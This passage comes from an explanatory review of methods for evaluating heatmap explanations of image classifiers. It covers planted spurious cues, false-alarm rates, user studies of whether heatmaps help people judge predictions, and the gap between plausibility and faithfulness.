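In a second experiment with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. One of these was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user names. The median ratings were:

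| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model one point lower than those who saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so they were undecided rather than opposed. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV works only if someone has thought of the right concept to test.

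### Artificial marks on chest X-rays

The choice of method may explain some of these poor results, since all four heatmap methods in the 2022 study use gradients. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested a wider range of methods on models that detect an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark edge to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training X-rays that showed the condition.

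They scored a heatmap only if adding the mark changed the model's prediction for that X-ray, so the mark certainly mattered. Their main score is the share of the mark's pixels that are among the hottest 10% of the heatmap. This score should be near zero when no training images had the mark and rise as more of them did. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when the mark was added.

SHAP came closest to this among the methods that can explain any model. It did very well on the tag but struggled with the lines, probably because it scores whole patches, and a patch can cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net, a classifier with built-in heatmaps, was the most consistent across the three marks. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the mark.

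The design has a gap because Sun and colleagues left out X-rays where the tag did not affect the prediction. A heatmap that highlights the tag on such an X-ray is misleading. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether heatmaps highlight a tag that affected the prediction than about whether they wrongly highlight one that didn't.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly combine many heatmaps before looking for a fault. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a segmentation program to find named parts in each image, such as "mane" or "watermark", and average the heatmap within each part. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. The average for "watermark" doesn't depend on the watermark's position, whereas a fixed reference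 region would not work because the watermark moves.

The watermark clearly stood out once 15% of the zebra training photographs had one. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3 among twelve parts, while accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between photographs with and without watermarks. Hinns and Martens see this high ranking as an early warning that measuring accuracy would not provide. But the small gap in accuracy also means the watermark changed few predictions, so a stricter test of reliance might classify the same model as sound. The researchers also had to tell the segmentation program to look for watermarks.

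Clustering heatmaps, as in the discovery of the horse watermark, does not require naming the cue in advance. Hinns and Martens warn that this method groups heatmaps mainly by position, so it could split a single watermark into several clusters if the watermark's position varies between images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that the method worked poorly with complex cues and with data in which very few images broke the link between cue and class. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also reports unreliable results, especially when the irrelevant feature usually appears with the object.

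Networks can use cues that are invisible to people. For example, they can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray and may use it as a shortcut for diagnosis. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for this shortcut by comparing three models: the model under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. For each model, they rank the regions of the image by average heatmap value. They then correlate the tested model's ranking with the sex classifier's, controlling for the balanced model's ranking. A high correlation means that the tested model emphasises the same regions as the sex classifier, beyond what the task requires.

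When nearly all training images linked the diagnosis to one sex, this correlation was about 0.9 for ResNet-50 on X-rays. It fell towards zero as the researchers added images that broke the link. This is a better test than comparing one faulty model with one sound model, because the score changes with the strength of the planted fault. But the test requires a record of each patient's sex and enough images to train a balanced model, so someone must already suspect that the model uses sex as a cue. Two models can also use the same region for different reasons.

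Two tests gave different results when the cue was missing from the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square on training photographs of sheep but not of cows. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. In one such photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep and gave no hint of the square. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction to the training photographs that influenced it most and making heatmaps for those.

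The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar test with a white square in the corner of car photographs. The hottest point of the faulty model's Grad-CAM map was in that corner for 100% of photographs with the square and 92% of those without it. For plain gradient maps, the figures were 96% and 56%. The sound model's maps rarely peaked there. Bacha and George show only one heatmap and used a different network, so it isn't clear which result is more typical, and developers can't count on a heatmap to reveal a cue that is missing from the photograph.

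### How many alarms are real

Suppose a developer checks 100 models, of which 10 are faulty. A heatmap score flags 8 of the faulty models and 18 of the 90 sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The score catches 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags only 20% of the sound ones, yet only 8 of the 26 alarms are real, or 31%. This happens because there are nine times as many sound models. If *p* is the share of models that are faulty, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

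$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

Experiments with planted faults often use about as many faulty models as sound ones. With 50 of each, a score that flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones would raise 50 alarms, of which 40, or 80%, would be correct. If only one model in 100 were faulty, about 4% of the alarms would be correct. A balanced experiment can therefore make a score look far more useful than it would be in practice.

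The score still has some value because it narrows 100 models down to 26 that need a closer look, and only 2 of the other 74 are faulty. For half of the flagged models to be faulty, the developer would have to reduce the false alarms from 18 to 8 without missing any more faulty models.

Few studies use enough fault-free models to measure the false-alarm rate. If a score flags none of 10 fault-free models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bang and colleagues compared one faulty model with one fault-free model in each test, which can't give a rate. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) counts both hits and false alarms, but for audio recordings instead of images. Its method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that the models had learned, found the fourth only vaguely, and raised no false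 alarms, but four shortcuts are too few for a precise hit rate.

The false-alarm rate may be high because scores vary so much between models that should be equivalent. *endoExplain* (2026) compares nine independently trained versions of a classifier for colonoscopy images on the same 172 images. One method's heatmaps failed to locate the lesion on 10.5% to 93.0% of the images, depending on the version. For the most stable method, the range was 4.1% to 25.0%. If a developer rejected any version that failed on more than half of the images, four of the five methods would lead them to reject some versions and accept others. Some versions may really have been worse than others, but the large differences between methods suggest that this does not fully explain the variation.

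### Faults that no location score can show

IoU, precision, recall and the pointing game measure only where a heatmap is hot, so they can't detect a fault if the misleading cue is in the same place as the proper evidence. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises apples only by their red colour, because every apple in its training data was red. Its heatmap would cover the apple, just like the heatmap of a model that uses shape, and both could get a perfect score even though the first model would fail on green apples.

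The same problem would have arisen in the digit test if the researchers had coloured the digits instead of adding a square. The faulty model's top pixel would probably have been on the digit, and its score could have matched the sound model's. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) tested a method on such coloured digits. The method splits a network's internal features into concepts and looks for misleading ones that affect decisions. It found the planted colour cue. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, suppressing the concepts it ranked highest raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points, which is direct evidence that those concepts mattered to the predictions.

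Texture, lighting and image sharpness can cause the same difficulty. A model might recognise a cat by the texture of its fur while ignoring its shape, and the heatmap would still highlight the cat. A colour tint or a change in brightness affects the whole image, so no region stands out as wrong. If a developer suspects such a cue, changing it and checking whether the predictions change is a more direct test than any location score. For the apple model, the developer could recolour the apples green.

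## Testing whether heatmaps help people judge a model

The scores in the previous sections apply to a heatmap by itself, but a user sees it together with the photograph and the prediction, and then has to make a decision. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, heatmaps made people doubt a faulty model, but most still did not reject it. Other researchers have measured usefulness by counting how often people succeed at tasks with right answers, instead of asking them how helpful the heatmaps seemed.

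### Two tasks and the groups to compare

In an accept-or-reject task, people see an image, the model's prediction and a heatmap, and decide whether the prediction is correct. Someone who knows the subject can often do this without using the heatmap or understanding the model. For example, anyone who can recognise a snowmobile can check the label "snowmobile" by looking at the image.

In an output-prediction task, people study a model's answers to some images and then predict its answers to new ones, including its mistakes. If the model is nearly always right, people can succeed by naming the object, so the test needs plenty of images that the model gets wrong. It is also better to show the new images without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues imagine a heatmap that only encodes the model's answer. People could read the answer from the heatmap and get a perfect score without learning how the model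 works.

The accuracy of the heatmap group means little without other groups to compare it with:

| Comparison group | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| People who see no heatmap | Whether the heatmap adds anything to what people already know |
| People who see a *trivial control*, a map made without consulting the explained model | Whether a gain comes from information about the model or just from pointing at the object |
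| People who see another kind of explanation, such as similar training images | Whether something else would help more |
| The model alone, with a rule that rejects predictions below a certain confidence | Whether a person improves on the model at all |

### Scoring accept-or-reject decisions

Suppose a model makes 80 correct and 20 wrong predictions, and two groups of people check them.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
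|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

Both groups made 80 right decisions, so overall accuracy alone would suggest that the heatmaps made no difference. But the heatmap group accepted 16 of the model's 20 errors, while the other group accepted 10. A person who accepted everything would also make 80 right decisions.

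Balanced accuracy, here the average of the share of correct predictions that people accept and the share of wrong predictions that they reject, exposes the problem:

$$\text{without: } \frac{0.875+0.50}{2}=0.69 \qquad \text{with: } \frac{0.95+0.20}{2}=0.58$$

Accepting everything would score 0.50.

The heatmaps could have had two separate effects here. They may have made people readier to accept any prediction, or worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates these effects with a measure called *d′*:

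$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of correct predictions accepted, *F* is the share of wrong predictions accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means people can't tell correct from wrong predictions. Without heatmaps, *d′* is 1.15 − 0 = 1.15. With heatmaps, it is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. In this example, heatmaps made people more willing to accept predictions and worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

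Which group did better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong prediction does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the group without heatmaps causes 10 × 5 + 10 = 60 units of harm and the heatmap group causes 16 × 5 + 4 = 84. The result also depends on the mix of images. With equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, the same behaviour would give 69% right decisions without heatmaps and 58% with them. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions separately.

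### Checking labels for everyday objects and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods*, asked 320 lay users and 11 machine learning experts to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34 image classifier. Of the lay users, 161 checked labels for ImageNet photographs of varied objects and animals, and 159 checked dog breeds. Each task used 450 photographs. The model had classified a third of them correctly and a third wrongly, and the remaining third contained tiny alterations that caused the model to misclassify them.

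Everyone saw the prediction, its confidence score and some typical photographs of the predicted class. Most groups also saw one kind of explanation. Extremal Perturbation, a heatmap method, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. The salient-object map came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph, so it served as a trivial control. Each person made 30 scored decisions.

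| What people saw in addition | Right decisions, ImageNet | Right decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, even though one contained no information about the model being explained. On dog breeds, people who saw similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. Two thirds of the predictions were wrong, so rejecting every prediction would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs.

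Heatmaps look more helpful on ordinary photographs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in the full dataset. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted predictions with at least 55% confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. But the salient-object map, like the real heatmaps, beat the rule by roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, so much of the benefit may have come from directing people's attention to the object.

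On ordinary photographs of dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the confidence rule, which was right 81.1% of the time. Only people who saw similar photographs did better than the rule, at 82.9%. Most lay users can't tell similar breeds apart, and they can't learn how from a heatmap that highlights a dog's body. On the altered dog photographs, explanations tended to make people accept the model's wrong answer.

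Similar training photographs can show that a prediction is wrong in a way that a heatmap can't. In one example, the model labelled a bee eater "lorikeet". Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label. But the similar training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked.

Five experts used Grad-CAM and made the right decision 68.0% of the time, while six used similar photographs and were right 76.7% of the time. Together, the two groups made only 330 decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 18 percentage points. No expert worked without an explanation, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

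### Convincing heatmaps for wrong predictions

*HIVE* reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants never saw the names of the predicted classes, so they had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds or objects. Two of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the image to example patches from the training photographs.

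In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct:

| Method and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
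| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. For BagNet on ImageNet, balanced accuracy was 0.51, practically the same as guessing.

The researchers call this confirmation bias, and they may be right. But the study had no group without explanations, because hiding the class names would have left such a group with nothing to judge. The figures show that people find explanations of wrong predictions convincing, but not how much less they would have believed the predictions without the explanations.

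In the distinction task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. They also had to say which class the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The results for birds were:

| Heatmaps | Found the correct class | Found the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, model right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Grad-CAM, model wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
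| BagNet, model right | 45.6% | 50.4% |
| BagNet, model wrong | 32.0% | 30.0% |

When the model was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps still identified the class it had predicted more than half the time, but they identified the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing. The heatmaps apparently gave people some idea of the model's prediction but did not help them notice that it was wrong.

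Despite these results, participants valued the explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Predicting what a model will do

Colin and colleagues tested output prediction with 1,150 participants in three situations. Each participant completed three rounds, each with five example images followed by seven test images. The examples came with the model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. The test images had no heatmaps. One group saw examples without heatmaps, and another saw a trivial control that highlighted visually prominent areas.

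The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people could not tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The first and third models were each wrong on half of the images, so people who relied on their knowledge of animals would do no better than chance.

For huskies, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 82.5% of the time over the three rounds, compared with 61.6% without heatmaps, which gives a usefulness score of 1.34.

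| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, which covers parts of the image | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for huskies, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for leaves. No method helped with foxes. The trivial control never produced a clear gain, so the improvements did not come just from seeing a colourful map.

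A heatmap of the husky classifier can show people a rule to apply to new photographs, for example that snow means "wolf". For the foxes, a heatmap might show that the model uses the ears, but people would also need to know which ear shape leads to which answer. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a smaller benefit in a similar test. Each of their 64 participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven new images and a horse in seven more. For each image, they could study 12 similar examples, including some where the network had missed the animal or detected one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for the examples.

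People with heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one image out of 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 images, so a person who answered yes every time would have scored 71%, although participants didn't know this.

Across all groups, people predicted 79.4% of correct detections, 46.9% of false detections and 36.7% of misses. They expected the network to be right on 67.3% of these images, but it was right on 42.9%.

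The heatmaps also changed what people noticed. When asked what the network responded to, people who had seen heatmaps mostly named things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs. These made up 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% in the other groups. They mentioned colour and background less often, so they could misjudge a network that relies on either.

### Where heatmaps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which included a comparison without heatmaps. In at least one comparison, 26 of these 47 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. A study can appear in all three counts, so the counts are not success rates. The review did not exclude studies for weak methods, and only about half of the 68 reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

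Whether heatmaps helped people depended more on the task than on the heatmap method. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or another fault in a model. They helped less often when people had to classify images themselves, and then usually only if the model was right, as one would expect if heatmaps make people more likely to follow the model. No study found a benefit when people had to work out why a model misclassified certain images.

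Müller also describes interviews in which professional developers explained how heatmaps help them come up with ideas about what a model is using. But some developers stopped looking for further faults once a few examples seemed to show a problem.

People can also fail to find a bias. In one experiment covered by the review, researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions printed on them. They tested the networks on photographs without captions to estimate whether each one relied more on the picture or the caption. They then showed 50 crowd workers heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. The workers correctly judged which was more important only 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when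 they were right.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the husky result, because the researchers used different heatmap methods and a snowy background may be easier to recognise in a heatmap than a line of text. But success with one planted cue doesn't guarantee success with another.

### Do automatic scores predict human performance?

User studies would be less necessary if a high IoU or pointing-game score meant people made better decisions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen checked this on the 150 correctly classified photographs from each of their two tasks. For each photograph, they measured how much the heatmap overlapped the box around the object and compared that with the share of people who made the right decision.

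For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both tasks, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at the highest correlation, IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy.

These correlations are limited evidence because, on average, only about two people judged each combination of photograph and explanation, which makes the accuracy figures for individual photographs very noisy. If the true accuracy varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average of 0.8, the observed correlation of 0.22 would be about 0.35 without this noise, which is still weak.

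The other limitation is that all of these predictions were correct, so the right decision was always to accept. The correlations show that better overlap did little to persuade people to accept correct predictions, but they don't show whether it helps people reject wrong ones.

*HIVE* includes wrong predictions and still reports almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and the pointing-game or IoU score of its Grad-CAM map. Participants' choices in the distinction task were not meaningfully related to these scores either.

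Faithfulness scores have not predicted usefulness any better. Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative relationship between their usefulness scores and scores on a deletion check. For huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. With only six methods per situation, the evidence is limited, but it is still a good reason not to choose a heatmap method for users by its deletion score.

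Kares and colleagues found similar disagreement when they compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Participants used the heatmaps to estimate how accurately a classifier recognised different classes. They estimated most accurately with Grad-CAM, although Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores. Their trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Some automatic scores were related to participants' performance, but better scores often went with worse estimates. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it ranks the three methods but does not show whether any of them helps.

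Müller, Thoß and colleagues found closer agreement between people and an automatic measure in *Interpretability Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, but on a different task. They showed people and a ResNet only the most important parts of each image and had both name what it depicted. Grad-CAM or XRAI selected some of these parts, and others came from people's eye movements or drawings.

When the heatmap methods chose the image parts, people and the network largely succeeded and failed in the same cases. Both could easily use Grad-CAM's selections for landscapes and indoor scenes but had trouble with those for objects, and the pattern was reversed for XRAI. When people chose the parts, the results for people and the network diverged. A classifier may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for people for testing whether a heatmap's highlighted area is recognisable, though this is a different task from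 judging whether a model's classification is correct.

### When the explanation is wrong

A misleading explanation can also turn people against good advice. In *Explanations Considered Harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. The explanations were text, not heatmaps. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly, but for six of these its explanation gave an irrelevant reason. In one, it correctly singled out the word "flowers" but said the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

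Among puzzles with correct answers, the students did significantly worse on those with misleading explanations than on those with sound ones. Their confidence did not fall significantly, so they may not have noticed that anything was wrong. However, the two kinds of explanation seem to have come with different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap. The study had so few students and puzzles that it is at most a warning about what might happen when a correct label comes with an implausible heatmap.

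Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested more directly how accurate an explanation needs to be. They point out that comparing real heatmap methods can't isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods also differ in appearance and complexity, so they used artificial data. Each of their 200 participants saw wavy curves overlaid with a heatmap and predicted whether a simulated AI would choose class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made this stretch hard to find without the heatmap.

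The researchers moved the highlighted stretch so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. The heatmap stayed visible throughout and showed where to look without revealing the class.

| Overlap with the relevant stretch | Equivalent IoU | Correct predictions | People who agreed that they understood the AI |
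|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 0.74 | 62.5% | Not given |
| 70% | 0.54 | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 0.38 | 52.5% | 37% |

The IoU values can be calculated from the overlap because the two stretches have the same length, without counting the slight noise added to each heatmap. An IoU of 0.54, which corresponds to 70% overlap, would pass the common threshold of 0.5 for locating an object, yet people at that level did little better than guessing. The drop in performance from 100% to 70% overlap was statistically significant, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

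A heatmap shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what matters there. Even perfectly placed heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others stayed close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule that the AI followed.

The figures may not apply to photographs, where people can recognise the whole object even if the colour is slightly off. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none. But it shows that an explanation's correctness can affect understanding when nothing else about it changes, which the comparisons between real methods could not establish.

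About two fifths of the people who saw the less accurate heatmaps believed they understood the AI, although their predictions were close to chance. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment with 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how often they predicted its answers correctly.

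## Why agreement with people can mislead, and the checks to add

People can find a heatmap convincing and still learn little about the model behind it. Ratings, overlap with a reference region and automatic raters share this weakness, because they all measure plausibility. The snowmobile photograph allows four cases:

| What the model relies on | What the heatmap highlights | Agreement with people |
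|---|---|---|
| Snowmobile | Snowmobile | High |
| Snowmobile | Helmet | Low |
| Helmet | Helmet | Low |
| Helmet | Snowmobile | High |

A heatmap can get a low agreement score because it accurately shows a faulty model's behavior, or because it misrepresents a sound model. A high score can come from a sound model, or from a heatmap method that outlines the main object regardless of what the model does. A developer can't tell from the score alone which explanation applies.

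A high score is weaker evidence that a model is sound if faulty models often get one too. Suppose 80% of models are sound. If a method's heatmaps score highly for 90% of sound models and 20% of faulty ones, a high score raises the chance that a model is sound from 80% to 95%. If the method nearly always outlines the object, and so its heatmaps score highly for 85% of faulty models, the chance rises only to 81%. Developers can't tell these two methods apart from ratings alone, because people like the heatmaps from both.

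A heatmap can match an object's outline perfectly and still be a poor explanation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows several heatmaps for a handwritten 3. One covers the whole digit, but the digit's strokes aren't enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9. A better one highlights the middle bar and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. A reference region drawn around the digit would count that empty space as background.

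### When plausibility is still worth measuring

Defenders of plausibility reply that people's opinion of heatmaps matters because heatmaps are for people. This is right when the user wants to know where something is, whatever the model used to reach its answer. A radiologist may want a program to point to a lesion, and a moderator may want to see which part of a photograph someone has edited. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) recommend one heatmap method as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation.

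Plausibility scores can also help a developer choose between methods that do equally well on faithfulness tests, since a faithful heatmap that nobody can read is of little use. They show which heatmaps users are likely to believe, including those for wrong predictions. A low score is a good reason to inspect an image. But plausibility scores can't support a claim that a model is safe, or that one method is more faithful than another.

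### Heatmaps that follow the picture

If a heatmap depends mainly on the picture, it may agree with people simply because objects stand out. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) studied this with small images. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, so they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They trained networks to tell the classes apart, then compared 16 heatmap methods with four maps that ignore the network: random numbers, the image itself, and two edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness.

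One of their scores is the share of a heatmap's importance that lies on the blocks. On two of the four tasks, when the background was smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the heatmap methods. In one of these tasks the blocks moved and rotated, and in the other the class depended on whether the two blocks had the same or opposite brightness. The moving blocks stood out more than most objects in real photographs, which helped the edge detector. The result shows that a map can score well on such images without using the network at all, though it doesn't prove that the heatmap methods made no use of it.

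A network can also use pixels that carry no information about the class by themselves. Suppose the same noise brightens a block and the background beside it. The network can subtract the background's brightness from the block's, which makes the block easier to detect. Statisticians call an input like the background pixel a suppressor. Clark and colleagues count importance on suppressors as an error. A heatmap that highlights them may still be faithful, but it would mislead anyone who takes every highlighted pixel as evidence for the class.

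A later study tested whether heatmaps can reveal reliance on a watermark, as in the case of the horse photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained three kinds of network. They measured how well each network separated the animals on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Watermark in the training photographs | Score on similar photographs | Score with the watermark on half of each class |
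|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| On half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The first network's drop to 0.79 confirms that it relied on the watermark. The researchers then made heatmaps with five methods, including LRP with the settings that had highlighted the horse watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means no special emphasis. Adding a watermark to a test photograph raised the ratio from about 1 to about 2, whichever network they explained.

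Whether the test photograph contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. The difference between the first two networks explained only 2% to 3%, even though one of them had learned to use the watermark as a clue to the class. The researchers also trained new networks with the colour encoding reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it.

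Highlighting the watermark may not always have been a mistake. The network trained without watermarks did slightly worse when they appeared, so they affected its output. The network trained on the balanced photographs may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the image underneath. The study didn't test Grad-CAM or LIME. Still, a developer who sees a highlighted watermark can't conclude that the model treats it as a sign of the class. They need to remove it and see whether the prediction changes.

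### Equal predictions, different heatmaps

A model may reach the same judgements as people in a different way. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic 25 people had found AI-generated images. They kept six existing networks fixed and trained a small network on top of each, using 1,367 images.

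Two of the networks, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, predicted the ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. When the researchers retrained the additional part from ten different starting points, each network's Grad-CAM maps stayed similar, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.99, partly because the researchers kept the original networks fixed. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, and for maps made by masking pixels, the average correlation was close to zero for nearly every pair of networks.

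Two other networks, VGG16 and VGG19, seemed to predict authenticity by tracking image quality. Their predictions correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.54 and 0.56, but these correlations fell to 0.01 and 0.03 once the researchers controlled for people's quality ratings. The heatmaps can't all show what people relied on, even if each one accurately shows what its own network used.

Two different heatmaps of the same network and image can also both be correct, because they may explain different things. Elisha and colleagues classify explanations by whether they cover one answer alone or compare it with an alternative, and by whether the answer is a single class, such as "husky", or a group, such as "dog". For a photograph of a sports car, they made three Grad-CAM maps to explain why the network chose "sports car", why it did not choose "convertible", and why it did not choose any other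 kind of car.

In the husky example, suppose that removing the highlighted fur lowers the score for "husky" from 0.70 to 0.30 and raises the score for "shih-tzu" from 0.10 to 0.50. The husky score minus the shih-tzu score falls from 0.60 to −0.20, so the fur matters greatly to the choice of breed. But the two scores still add up to 0.80, so the fur hardly affects whether the network recognises a dog. This result would support the heatmap as an explanation of why the network chose husky over shih-tzu, but count against it as an explanation of why the network recognised a dog.

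Elisha and colleagues propose four scores based on this idea. The method Iterated Integrated Attributions ranked first on all four, but only third on an older score for comparisons between classes. The researchers suspect that the older score is at fault, partly because the method's heatmaps look focused. They may be right, but they are using the heatmaps' appearance to judge a test that was supposed to be independent of appearance.

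### Training a model to agree

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, made agreement with people part of a model's training. They worked with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and 8,080 questions about images. Each image had a box around the evidence for the answer. The training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program makes a heatmap for each answer and calculates the share of its importance that lies inside the box.
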